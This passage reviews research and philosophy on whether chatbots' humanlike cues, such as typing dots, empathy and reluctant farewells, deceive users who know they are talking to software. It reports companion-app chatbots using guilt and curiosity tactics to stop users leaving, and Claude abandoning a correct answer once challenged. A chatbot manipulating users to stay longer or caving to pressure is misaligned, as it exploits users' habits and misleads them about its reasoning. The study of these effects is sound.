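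*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured human-like cues in the wording of four chatbots from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each chatbot, on friendship, life coaching, careers or general planning. Three language models then checked every reply for 13 human-like behaviors, and the study measured a fourteenth by counting pronouns. The behaviors include outright claims, such as having a body, and ways of building a relationship with the user, such as showing empathy.

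All four chatbots had similar profiles. First-person pronouns and validation of the user were the only behaviors that appeared in more than half of the messages from all four. Human-like behavior was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, and one human-like reply made another more likely. A developer who checks only single replies will therefore miss much of what a user encounters. The models are now old, and the method doesn't measure timing or tone of voice, so it doesn't cover typing dots.

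### Habit and inference

The two main explanations of why such cues affect people differ on how much the user has to infer, though both may be right.

The older explanation comes from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued in the 1990s that people treat computers and other media much as they treat each other. Bhat and Long recount that in Reeves and Nass's early work, people responded socially to machines with only minimal social cues, such as a voice or turn-taking. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* that research in this tradition has found people applying social norms to interfaces even when they know they are not dealing with a person. On this view, the cue triggers a habitual response, which does not require the user to believe anything false.

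Some users carry human social habits over to chatbots, such as saying goodbye when they could just close the window. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg" in 23 percent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5 percent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. Among the longest conversations, the share was above half.

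The newer explanation, from Maynard's *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), starts from "epistemic vigilance", Dan Sperber and colleagues' term for how people check what they hear for reasons to doubt it while still working out what it means. If they find nothing suspicious, they provisionally accept the message. People have tuned this check to other people. Someone who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it, and someone who listens patiently to another person's troubles is giving up time she could spend elsewhere.

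Language models can produce fluent, patient replies with almost no effort. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because the model really does write fluently and help, but its fluency doesn't indicate understanding and its help doesn't indicate goodwill. People have learned to discount advertising, which is also easy to produce, but Maynard thinks they don't discount chatbots' replies in the same way. The replies seem to have taken effort and to fit the particular user, and there is usually no visible motive behind them.

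*Honest Non-Signals* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, describes showing Claude a well-known optical illusion, doctored so that one circle really was larger than the other. Claude said that one was larger. When Mishra asked whether it wasn't the familiar illusion, Claude apologized and said the circles were equal. A person who backed down like this would seem to have looked again and changed their mind. Mishra thinks Claude apologized simply because an apology is the kind of text that tends to follow a challenge.

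Other researchers would not use the word "honest". *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a human or an AI had written pieces of health advice. The paper calls the human-sounding wording in the AI's advice a dishonest signal because it indicates human qualities that the AI lacks, and concludes that this wording probably made participants worse at telling the two apart. Maynard would agree that the AI lacks those qualities, but he uses "honest" to describe the trait the AI displays, while the paper uses "dishonest" to describe what the trait leads a reader to think.

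Whether a cue deceives depends more on what the reader concludes from it than on whether the cue is real. Kant's householder really has packed a bag, so the bag is an honest non-signal in Maynard's sense, but it still deceives the thief. Likewise, a chatbot's warmth could be a real feature of its output and still deceive someone, if the other conditions for deception hold.

Maynard's label also doesn't fit every cue in the table. He says that voice systems use pauses and fillers "performatively", to sound natural. An "um" with no uncertainty behind it imitates hesitation. The apparent lack of self-interest is also misleading in companion apps, because their makers earn money from subscriptions and advertising. Maynard acknowledges that the companies behind chatbots may have interests, but he limits his argument to systems meant to be useful and leaves deliberate manipulation aside.

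Maynard describes his hypothesis as untested. The most striking result he cites is from Hackenburg and colleagues, who studied nearly 77,000 people and 19 language models and found that AI-written messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones. They measured short-term changes of opinion on particular topics, which doesn't show that vigilance had failed, and they didn't ask people what they thought about the chatbot. Maynard expects the effect he proposes to weaken among users who have been warned, have seen the system make mistakes, know the subject well, or are comparing its answers with other sources.

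### What happens at goodbye

The clearest evidence that a cue changes behavior comes from De Freitas and colleagues' work on farewells. They first audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot, and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers read the 200 replies from each app and marked those that used emotional tactics to discourage the user from leaving.

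The share was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. For Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness app, it was zero. The paper's headline figure of 37 percent is the average of the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 percent. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon.

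De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes. The experimenters then told participants that the required time was over and had them send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of the manipulative messages from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The effect size in the table, Cohen's *d*, is the difference from the friendly farewell divided by the spread among participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

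| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds spent afterward | Average messages sent afterward | Effect on time (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 | – |
| Mentions one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 1.02 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
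| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The message in the fifth row is the closest to "Leaving so soon?". It kept people 27 seconds longer than the friendly farewell did, a real but modest effect. Jessie said "You're leaving already?" and then added a statement about just getting to know each other, so the experiment doesn't isolate the question's effect. The participants also hadn't decided for themselves to leave.

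To find out why participants stayed, the researchers asked how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five messages. Guilt did not explain any of the effects. One of the guilt questions was whether the participant had felt like apologizing to the chatbot, as someone who believed she had hurt it probably would. This suggests that people stayed without believing they had hurt the chatbot, but the evidence is weak because, as De Freitas and colleagues point out, a single short chat may not create the closeness that guilt needs.

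Politeness fits the pattern better. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after the goodbye. In 75 percent, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 percent they were courteous about it. The courteous share was 55 percent when Jessie had suggested that they were leaving too soon. Some people reassured Jessie or offered to talk again later. People behave this way when habit obliges them to end a conversation properly, as Reeves and Nass would predict, and they can do so while knowing that Jessie is a program.

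The "one more thing" message may have led participants to believe, falsely, that Jessie already had something more to say. Everyone in that group whose conversation the researchers read was curious about what it was. But the experimenters had written the message in advance, and the model composed a continuation only if the participant answered, so no continuation existed when the message was sent. Because the message was a statement ("I want to say one more thing"), this isn't a case of deceiving by form alone.

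### Impressions of warmth and humanness

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the behaviors they had counted affect real users. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to behave in human-like ways often and the other rarely. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants gave the first version an average of 4 and the second 3.25, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.411. This means that a randomly chosen participant from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

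People can call something human-like, however, without believing that it has an inner life. In validation work before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had people read some of the test conversations and rate both sides on the same scale. The simulated user scored 4.46 and the chatbots 3.47, although both were language models, so the ratings evidently reflect how the text reads. The two versions of Gemini also differed in many behaviors at once, including false claims about having a body, so nobody can say how much a pronoun or a sympathetic question contributed.

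Cox and colleagues came closer to varying only one cue. Their 234 participants each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a difficult feeling. One group saw a panel for five seconds before the advice that presented the chatbot's "thinking" in caring terms, such as an aim to offer a safe and supportive environment. A second group saw a panel that stressed expertise, and a third saw no panel. The researchers used the same prompt to generate everyone's advice.

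The caring panel raised perceived empathy from 46 to 56 on a 100-point scale, and warmth from 4.0 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. These differences are roughly 0.4 standard deviations, somewhat below what researchers call a medium effect. The expertise panel raised understanding and trust from 62 to 72. Neither panel significantly changed whether people wanted to talk to the chatbot again.

The group that saw the expertise panel waited just as long as the group that saw the caring one, but found the chatbot significantly less emotionally responsive, and no more responsive than the group without a panel did. A five-second pause therefore doesn't make a chatbot seem caring by itself. The difference came from the panel's text, which consisted of first-person statements about the chatbot's aims.

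After the conversations, Cox and colleagues also asked everyone how much they believed that chatbots have feelings and intelligence. They used the answers only to check that the groups were comparable, and found no significant difference between them. Because the question came after the treatment, the answers are also evidence about whether the panel changed those beliefs, and they show no sign that it did. With fewer than 80 people in each of the two groups that matter most, the experiment could have missed a small change. It is still one of the few experiments to measure both the impression and the belief, and it detected a change only in the impression.

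Cues can also affect how much people reveal. According to *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), designers who want users to open up use fillers such as "hmm", the user's name and questions like "How was your weekend?" Memory can have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment that Cox and colleagues describe, people felt less judged by a chatbot that presented itself as unable to remember them. They may have drawn a sensible conclusion about what would happen to their words, without believing the chatbot was a friend.

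A 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, summarized by Ferrario and colleagues, pooled experiments on text chatbots and found that human-like cues had a small positive effect, on average, on users' social responses. The effect varied with the type of cue and the structure of the conversation. Klein's outcomes included attitudes, feelings, rapport, trust and behavior, so the average doesn't show whether users' beliefs changed. Human-like cues can also backfire by seeming uncanny or by irritating experienced users.

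### Mistakes about what the program is doing

The best experimental evidence of false belief concerns what the program is doing while the user waits, rather than whether it has feelings. One participant who saw the caring panel wrote that it helped them "trust that it was taking its time to answer me seriously". Another thought the chatbot was deliberating about their circumstances. Both conclusions were natural but wrong, because the panel stayed on the screen for a fixed five seconds and its text played no part in producing the advice.

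An experiment with typing is a purer case because it left the content alone. Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, built three versions of a chatbot on the same language model. One displayed its text at high speed, one hesitated as it typed, and one both hesitated and edited itself, deleting or replacing words. Participants tried all three and liked the self-editing version best, describing it as natural and thoughtful. They liked the version that only hesitated least, and it drew comments such as "dumb" and "robotic", so human-like cues don't always improve a chatbot.

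Participants particularly valued the self-editing as a sign of intelligence and of an ability to correct errors. The program, however, chose what to edit at random, without detecting any mistakes. It swapped words for synonyms from a dictionary service and deleted fillers from a prepared list. When a person corrects a sentence on screen, it indicates that they have reread it and found a problem, and these users interpreted the program's edits the same way. Zhou and Hu present the experiment as preliminary, and they recorded comments about the chatbots without testing what people believed about the mechanism. Still, it shows how a signal that contains no statement can lead people to credit a program with a process that isn't taking place.

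### Beliefs about the machine's mind

Researchers have also surveyed people more directly about whether AI has a mind. In the best-known survey, *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked Americans about ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience, meaning feelings and sensations. Sixty-seven percent attributed at least some to it, though a person could do so while thinking ChatGPT's consciousness slight or unlikely. People who were more familiar with AI attributed more, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, so ignorance of the technology is not an obvious explanation. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, reports that a 2025 survey by Kang and colleagues also found a majority.

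A survey of this kind can't show that cues caused the belief, because everyone answers about the same product. Studies that compare passages of dialogue give better evidence. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes one in which people judged how conscious a language model seemed. The model's expressions of emotion and reflection on its own thinking influenced them more than its displays of knowledge did. But a cue that made the model seem more conscious to some participants made it seem less so to others. For example, one user may take "Oh no" as a sign of dismay, while another may find it overacted.

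It's also unclear what people mean when they say that a chatbot is conscious. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that this claim could express. A respondent may give the answer that seems expected, or show loyalty to an online community of enthusiasts. A user may imagine that her companion has feelings because it makes the conversation more fun, as people do with cartoon characters. Someone else may treat the chatbot as conscious as a precaution, without judging that it is. Peters counts an attitude as belief only if the person treats the claim as true in her own reasoning and decisions. By that standard, an answer on a questionnaire is weak evidence of belief, and so is a remark that a chatbot "cared", which several of Cox and colleagues' participants made.

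Peters's distinction also applies in reverse. A person may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious yet feel guilty after insulting one, which suggests an attitude that her stated opinion doesn't reveal. Surveys about AI consciousness have relied on what people say, so they could miss some of people's beliefs as well as record beliefs they don't hold.

Measuring how much users trust a chatbot doesn't show whether they believe it has experiences. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish the belief that a model has experiences from the belief that it is intelligent. *The Embodied Hijack* cites their experiment as evidence that attributions of mental states predict trust in a model's advice differently from judgments of its intelligence alone. A user may take a chatbot's advice because she thinks it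 is clever, so an experiment that finds more trust after a warm message hasn't shown that she thinks the chatbot cares about her.

Longer contact may change beliefs more than a ten-minute experiment can. Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month. In two-hour interviews afterward, participants saw what the system had inferred about their values, how it would answer questions in their place, and how it explained its conclusions. Thirteen of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. But this change of belief was self-reported, the sample was tiny, and there was no comparison group. Relational cues may also have had little to do with the change, because the participants had seen detailed evidence of what the system could infer. And understanding someone's values doesn't imply sharing them or caring about the person.

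Users' stated beliefs about an AI may be inconsistent. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that people regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems don't have them, especially when the system uses language and responds to what they say. These people might be speaking loosely, responding out of habit, or holding two conflicting beliefs. Only in the last case would they hold a false belief despite knowing that they are talking to a machine.

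## Whether someone who knows it is an AI can still be deceived

Most people who chat with ChatGPT or Replika know that they are talking to software. This suggests that such programs fool nobody, and it is the most serious objection to the idea that chatbots deceive through the form of their messages. As an argument, it runs:

1. Most users know that they are talking to software.
2. A user who knows this doesn't believe that the software is concerned about her, thinks about her between conversations or minds when she leaves.
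3. Deceiving someone requires that she hold a false belief.
4. Therefore, relational cues don't deceive most users.

Philosophers' usual definitions of deception all support the premise that it requires a false belief. Whether most users know they are talking to an AI depends on the service. Someone who downloads Replika knows, but someone who opens a help window on a shop's website may not. Marchegiani's *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* cites a 2023 study in which people could tell humans from AI systems only 60 percent of the time, slightly better than chance. Whether users who do know can still be deceived depends on whether that knowledge rules out false beliefs about concern, attention and attachment.

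### Chatbot talk as make-believe

The best case for the objection comes from *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023). Most major theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is meaningless, because no speaker intended anything by it, yet people understand it and learn from it. Mallory explains this by arguing that people who chat with a machine are playing a game of make-believe.

He takes the idea from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When children declare that the floor is lava, they decide what everyone in the game should imagine. A prop is an object that helps determine what people should imagine. A child playing with a doll is supposed to imagine a baby, and to imagine that the doll is that baby. Nobody needs to have made the prop for this purpose. An actor could stab Caesar with a banana, and if cracks in a rock happened to spell out a story about three bears, people could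 still enjoy it. A chatbot's text can therefore be a prop even if no one meant anything by it. When ELIZA prints "Who else in your family takes care of you?", the user is supposed to imagine that a therapist has asked her a question.

Mallory applies this to the best-known anecdote about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took such reactions as signs of "powerful delusional thinking". Mallory points out that if the secretary had been deluded, she would have had to believe that she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might also have worried about switching it off at night. More plausibly, she wanted privacy while she typed about personal matters, much as a theatergoer might not want a colleague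 to watch her cry.

This argument provides a way to tell whether a user believes something about a chatbot or only imagines it. Beliefs affect a person's other beliefs and plans, while imaginings mostly affect only the game of make-believe. By this test, many users would count as playing. For example, someone who says her companion app misses her doesn't usually leave it running overnight to keep it company. Mallory accepts that others really are mistaken, such as people who argue with a Twitter bot believing it is a person.

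But Mallory compares make-believe mainly with one alternative, the belief that the program is an intelligent agent. A user who doesn't believe that can still have a smaller false belief about the program, such as that it paused because it was weighing her words. Mallory's test would easily miss this belief, because it wouldn't make her worry about switching the program off.

### Where the fiction begins and ends

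People who knowingly enjoy an illusion seem to have little reason to object to it. Ferrario and colleagues report that Bakir and McStay, writing about companion apps, credit the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh with the view that such an illusion isn't necessarily a moral problem when users are aware of it and engage with it for a purpose such as entertainment. Bakir and McStay suggest that deception may be acceptable if it is consensual and the deceiver has no malign intent.

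Coeckelbergh's *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2017) develops his view in response to Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who worked for Apple and in 1993 compared interface design to stage magic. According to Tognazzini, a magician may play a character with supernatural powers during the show, as long as he doesn't claim to have them outside the theater. Likewise, designers may create a warm and intelligent character if users understand that the computer is neither. Tognazzini also describes how magicians manipulate time. One technique is to do the trick before the audience starts to look for it, much as a chatbot does when it finishes its reply and then displays typing dots.

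Coeckelbergh's position gives the objection less support than the summary suggests. He agrees that a performance need not be a problem if everyone knows it is a show, and that claiming the machine has emotions is a problem. But he doubts that people experience illusion and reality separately. Someone playing Pokémon Go crosses a real street to catch an imaginary creature, and to the player this is a single activity. Coeckelbergh would rather stop talking about deception and ask what designers, users and machines are performing together. If he is right about the experience, "She knows it's only a show" may describe a user better when she is reflecting on her chats than when she is in the middle of one.

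Plays and novels also have boundaries that an ordinary chat lacks.

| | A play or novel | A chat |
|---|---|---|
| How it begins | The curtain rises, or the cover says "a novel" | The user opens the window where she also looks up train times |
| Who takes part | Characters, who talk to each other | The user as herself, talking about her own day |
| What to take as fact | Perhaps the setting | The train times, but perhaps not the sympathy beside them |
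| How it ends | With applause or a last page | At no fixed point, and her remarks may come back next week |

A person who asks a chatbot to play a pirate has started the fiction herself and can call it off, but in a companion app the fiction may have no obvious end. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) also defends a make-believe account, and it pays particular attention to what people imagine artificial agents are doing when nobody is looking at them. A companion that says "You mentioned your sister last week" encourages a user to imagine that it has had a week of its own.

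A greater difficulty is that conversations with a chatbot mix fact and fiction. Mallory says that people often use make-believe to learn about the real world. Someone who asks a pocket calculator for a sum is pretending that it can answer, and someone who reports that "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" is relying on a claim from the pretence as fact. A chatbot's user has to do this all the time, and nothing on the screen shows her which statements to believe and which only to imagine. For example, "I'll remember that" could be a fictional character's line or a description of a storage feature.

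Mallory's example of the film *Fargo* shows that someone can know she is watching fiction and still be deceived. The opening caption says that the film is based on true events, although the story is largely invented. A viewer who believes the caption still knows that the actors aren't criminals, but she is wrong about how much of the story is fiction.

### What the word "AI" leaves open

A user who learns that she is talking to an AI still doesn't know whether this program stores what she writes, whether the pause before its reply reflects any computation, whether it has anything like a preference about the conversation, or whether her leaving would affect it. Chatbots differ on the first two points, so she can't settle them from general facts about AI.

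Knowing what kind of party one is dealing with rarely prevents deception about the details. A shopper may know that she is talking to a salesman who is paid on commission, but he can still lead her to believe that the discount is about to expire by repeatedly glancing at the clock.

Some of the experiments on waiting and typing are counterexamples to the objection. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot but still mistook a fixed pause for deliberation, or random edits for error correction.

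A narrower version of the objection is that people who know they are talking to an AI don't believe it cares about them. This is probably true of many users, but it depends on what they think an AI is. Someone who believes that advanced AI systems have feelings, as a good number of survey respondents seem to, can know that she is talking to an AI and still conclude that the AI is sad to see her go.

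### The user's part in the illusion

The media scholar Simone Natale thinks the debate puts too much weight on whether people are fooled. He uses the term "banal deception" for misleading mechanisms so embedded in how a medium works that they seem indistinguishable from it. Natale (2024), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, gives the example of cinema, whose inventors drew on decades of research into perception to make still images look like continuous movement. Audiences enjoy the effect while knowing it is an illusion. Similarly, Replika and Amazon's Alexa don't pass as human, but their voices and personalities encourage people to respond socially. Natale cites research showing that Replika users may become strongly attached to the chatbot even though they know it is software.

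Natale holds that users take an active part in this deception. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) apply the idea to chatbots in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*. They argue that users fill the gaps in an interface with their own social expectations and help keep the conversation humanlike by responding as they would to a person. They hope that users who notice they are doing this will be able to stop. They also want regulators to examine conversations over long periods, because a screenshot can't show a habit forming.

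They suggest that typing dots and empathetic phrasing keep users thinking by reflex, but they report no experiment that tests this. In the same passage, they cite *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, in which Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about inaccurate information from ChatGPT, such as oversimplified or outdated answers. That survey provides little evidence about the effects of typing dots or empathetic phrasing.

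Natale can call these cases deception because he defines it broadly, as any signal that conveys a false or misleading impression. The traditional definition requires a false belief, and a person can have an impression without believing it. A filmgoer sees movement in a series of stills but doesn't believe anything false about the screen, so on the traditional definition the film hasn't deceived her. Banal deception therefore doesn't refute the objection, but it draws attention to effects that the objection leaves out, which don't depend on false belief.

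Users also don't consent just by participating. A filmgoer pays for the illusion, but someone who asks a chatbot about trains may not have wanted any warmth. Kant's thief participates too, by inferring that the owner of the suitcase is leaving, but he doesn't consent to being deceived.

### Responding against one's belief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler has described how a person can react as if something were true while sincerely denying it. One of her examples is a glass-floored walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but many tremble when they do. In 2008 Gendler introduced the word "alief" for the automatic or habitual response behind the trembling, which combines a way of perceiving the situation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, these are roughly a long drop, fear and an urge to get back. The visitor can't get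 rid of the response by reading the engineers' report, because alief isn't sensitive to evidence in the way belief is.

"Leaving so soon?" could trigger an alief that combines the impression of a disappointed friend, a twinge of guilt and an urge to explain. A user could have this response and still sincerely say that nobody is disappointed.

Some evidence suggests that how a chatbot seems to people can differ from what they believe about it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes research in which participants rated how conscious AI assistants seem in conversation and, separately, whether they are actually conscious. Ratings of how conscious the assistants seemed correlated only about 0.3 with the other items, so they were a poor guide to what a person believed. People in the online discussions examined in *Emotional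 Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described AI systems as companions and treated the conversations as emotionally significant despite knowing that the systems were artificial.

If alief isn't belief, someone who only feels the twinge isn't deceived on the traditional definition, just as the walkway doesn't deceive the visitor about its strength. Eric Schwitzgebel, however, treats belief as a broad pattern in how a person acts, feels and reasons, so someone with a mixed pattern may be somewhere between believing and not believing. On his view, a moment of guilt at the end of a chat would count for little. But if a user regularly changed her evening plans so that her companion wouldn't be alone, her denials would no longer settle what she believed, and she might be at least partly deceived. Mallory's test supports the same conclusion, because the user's supposed imagining would have started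 to guide her life outside the game.

A company that wants people to stay in its app doesn't need them to believe anything. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, participants stayed longer after a chatbot gave a reluctant farewell, but they showed little sign of thinking they had hurt it. If users don't hold a false belief, critics may have to call these farewells manipulative instead of deceptive.

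### What disclosure changes

If some responses come from habit, telling people they are talking to an AI should correct their beliefs about its identity more reliably than it changes their feelings. The evidence is thin and depends on what people were told and what they had assumed.

The largest effect comes from a 2019 study of sales conversations by Luo and colleagues, which Marchegiani describes. When customers didn't know that the seller was a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced human workers. When they knew, sales fell by 80 percent and the conversations were shorter. Disclosure therefore matters to people who would otherwise assume that they are talking to a person. The study is much weaker evidence about users who have known from the start, and some of the drop may have come from customers doubting a machine's competence, rather than no longer believing that it cared.

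People may respond to a human label even when they don't believe it. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants revealed more about themselves to a chatbot, and found it more supportive, when researchers introduced it as a person. This reportedly held even for participants who knew it wasn't a person. The experiment had only 22 participants, too few to establish this, but one would expect this pattern if social cues work partly through habit.

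In *CompanionSim* (2026), people rated chatbot dialogues for likability, humanlikeness, cognitive trust (confidence in someone's competence and reliability) and affective trust (trust based on an emotional bond). When the chatbot mentioned that it was an AI, its ratings for likability and cognitive trust fell. The paper doesn't report a drop in humanlikeness or affective trust. A disclaimer may therefore make a chatbot seem less likable and less reliable without weakening the emotional impression it was meant to correct. However, the dialogues were synthetic, so the results may not apply to people who have their own AI companion.

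The same research found that an AI's claims about having a relationship with the user lowered all four ratings, even without a disclaimer. Frequent AI users gave higher ratings on all four scales, especially for trust. Experience with AI evidently doesn't make people immune to its appeal, although people who trust AI may use it more.

None of these experiments shows what happens when a user sees the same notice every day for months. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form, so a single session may end before the user forms any attachment that a notice could affect.

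Some policies already require chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. In an opinion paper published in February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argue that these reminders may be ineffective and could even worsen the distress of people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They don't reject all reminders, but want them to be carefully worded and timed. They also call for research into how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026), so the harm they describe is a reasonable worry but not yet a finding.

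Their worry makes sense if users can become attached to an AI without mistaking it for a person. A lonely user who already knows that her companion is software learns nothing from the hourly notice and may feel worse. She might learn more from a notice about a particular cue, such as the fixed length of the pause before each reply. Ferrario and colleagues found that most transparency proposals are less specific and don't cover how disclosure should work over time or how it interacts with the humanlike cues around it.

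### Autonomy after disclosure

Marchegiani's argument helps explain why a false belief about a chatbot matters. It concerns autonomy, the ability to act according to one's own values, and applies two tests to a person's decisions. Under the intention test, a mistake undermines her autonomy if it keeps her choice from fitting her intention. A traveler who boards a train to Cambridge believing it goes to Oxford has made such a mistake. Under the materiality test, which Marchegiani adapts from the law on informed consent to medical treatment, information is material if a reasonable person in the decision-maker's position would take it into account.

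In Marchegiani's main example, a woman named Smith reports a spam post through a help chat, unaware that an AI is answering. She is patient and polite because she doesn't want to offend a human employee, and she gives personal details partly to build a connection. Since the AI can't be offended or form a connection, her actions don't achieve what she intends. A reasonable person would also want to know who was asking before deciding what to reveal. Her mistake therefore undermines her autonomy on both tests. Marchegiani compares her case to a scam in which a stranger texts a mother, pretends to be her child and asks for money.

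The argument as written is about chatbots whose makers conceal that they are AIs, so disclosure removes the mistake it depends on. But both tests apply to any false belief or ignorance that bears on a decision, and some of these remain after disclosure. Suppose Smith knows she is talking to an AI and stays another ten minutes because she thinks it would be upset if she left. If it wouldn't be upset, her action again fails to achieve its purpose. Or suppose she tells it about her sister because she wrongly assumes it will forget. A reasonable person in her position would have wanted to know that it stores what she says.

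The materiality test could also cover the reason for a message. A user deciding whether to answer "Leaving so soon?" might want to know that a company designed the question to keep her in the app. She doesn't need to have a false belief about this, because on Marchegiani's tests ignorance can also undermine autonomy. The argument therefore covers some cases that the traditional definition of deception excludes, but not every case. A user who is only asking about trains may have no decision that depends on whether the chatbot's friendly tone is sincere.

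It also helps little with the case of someone who responds purely from habit. Imagine a user who knows that the chatbot won't miss her and knows why the company wrote the farewell, but still types three more messages before she closes the window. She had meant to leave, yet she passes both tests because she isn't mistaken or ignorant about anything relevant.

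## Whether what the cues convey is false

Suppose the user who had a bad day believes that the chatbot's "Oh no" came from dismay. If something in the program was dismayed, her belief is true and she has not been deceived. Whether she is deceived therefore depends on what happened in the program as well as on what she believes.

Danaher proposes a definition of deception for machines. On his account, robotic deception occurs when:

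1. a robot uses a signal, such as a speech act or a humanlike cue;
2. the signal violates the expectations or norms that people usually associate with it, most often because it is objectively false or misleading; and
3. this serves an ulterior end, which may be the robot's own or a third party's.

He defines robots as machines with bodies, but he illustrates his discussion with questions people ask Siri, and none of the three conditions requires a body. The second condition makes truth relevant, because people expect an "Oh no" to come from someone who is dismayed, and a program violates that expectation if nothing in it corresponds to dismay.

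### What a signal can misrepresent

Danaher sorts deceptive signals by what they are about. In external state deception, the signal concerns the world outside the robot. For example, a medical robot might mislead a patient about her health to tempt her into treatment she doesn't need. Danaher thinks the ordinary rules about deceiving people cover such cases. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, and in hidden state deception, it uses a signal to conceal one that it has.

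Danaher's main example of a hidden state is a robot that averts its eyes while a hidden camera keeps recording. The example comes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay on how home robots could invade people's privacy. Critics often call such designs "dishonest anthropomorphism", meaning that a machine's humanlike look or behavior misleads people about what it is doing. Danaher objects that they also use the term for deception about superficial states, although either kind of deception can occur without the other. A robot whose eyes can see may still look away while its hidden camera records, and another may seem to look at you although it can't see anything.

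A chatbot can signal a superficial state by saying "Oh no." It could also use a question to hide a state it has, for example by asking "Just between us?" before passing the answer to an advertising department.

The philosopher Judith Simon divides the subject differently in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA. People may be wrong about whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, about the machine's capacities, about content that someone made with it, such as a faked video, or about its function, as when they take a chatbot for a search engine that retrieves existing text. Mistakenly believing that the chatbot is dismayed would be an error about its capacities. Simon considers it obvious that current AI systems only simulate empathy. She refers to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions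 in Chinese by following rules. She takes it to show that simulating understanding isn't understanding, and extends this to empathy without a separate argument.

### Whether simulated feeling can be feeling

Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, is the best-known defender of this view. She worries that robots that cry, laugh or express concern make people think a relationship is mutual when it isn't. Danaher quotes her as granting that simulated thinking might be real thinking, but saying that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". In the Scientific American interview *Social Technologies Are Making Us Less Social*, Turkle says that people took this position when research on the subject started in the 1970s, but that it has since gone away. People now tell her they would be happy to talk to Siri if it could fool them a little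 better. In a New York Times article excerpted by MIT News, she writes that machines have not known the arc of a human life and "feel nothing of the human loss or love we describe to them".

The contrast between simulated thinking and simulated feeling is somewhat intuitive. A program that simulates adding numbers does add them, but a program that simulates a storm doesn't make anything wet. Turkle's critics deny that feeling is like the storm, though, and stating the contrast as a slogan doesn't show that they are wrong.

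Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, defend designers who deliberately give robots a social presence. According to Danaher, they think critics such as Turkle rely on an outdated picture of the mind, in which an expression of emotion is honest if it matches a private inner state. On the theories they prefer, emotions are ways for two or more parties to coordinate their behavior. A frown or a sympathetic noise signals to the other party what to do next, and whether it is "true" depends on how well it does this.

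They also argue that humanlike cues trigger immediate emotional reactions without people reasoning about another mind, so designs that use them do not "require any false beliefs". This fits the evidence that people respond socially to machines out of habit. But a cue that doesn't need a false belief to work may still produce one, as when users mistook random edits for error correction.

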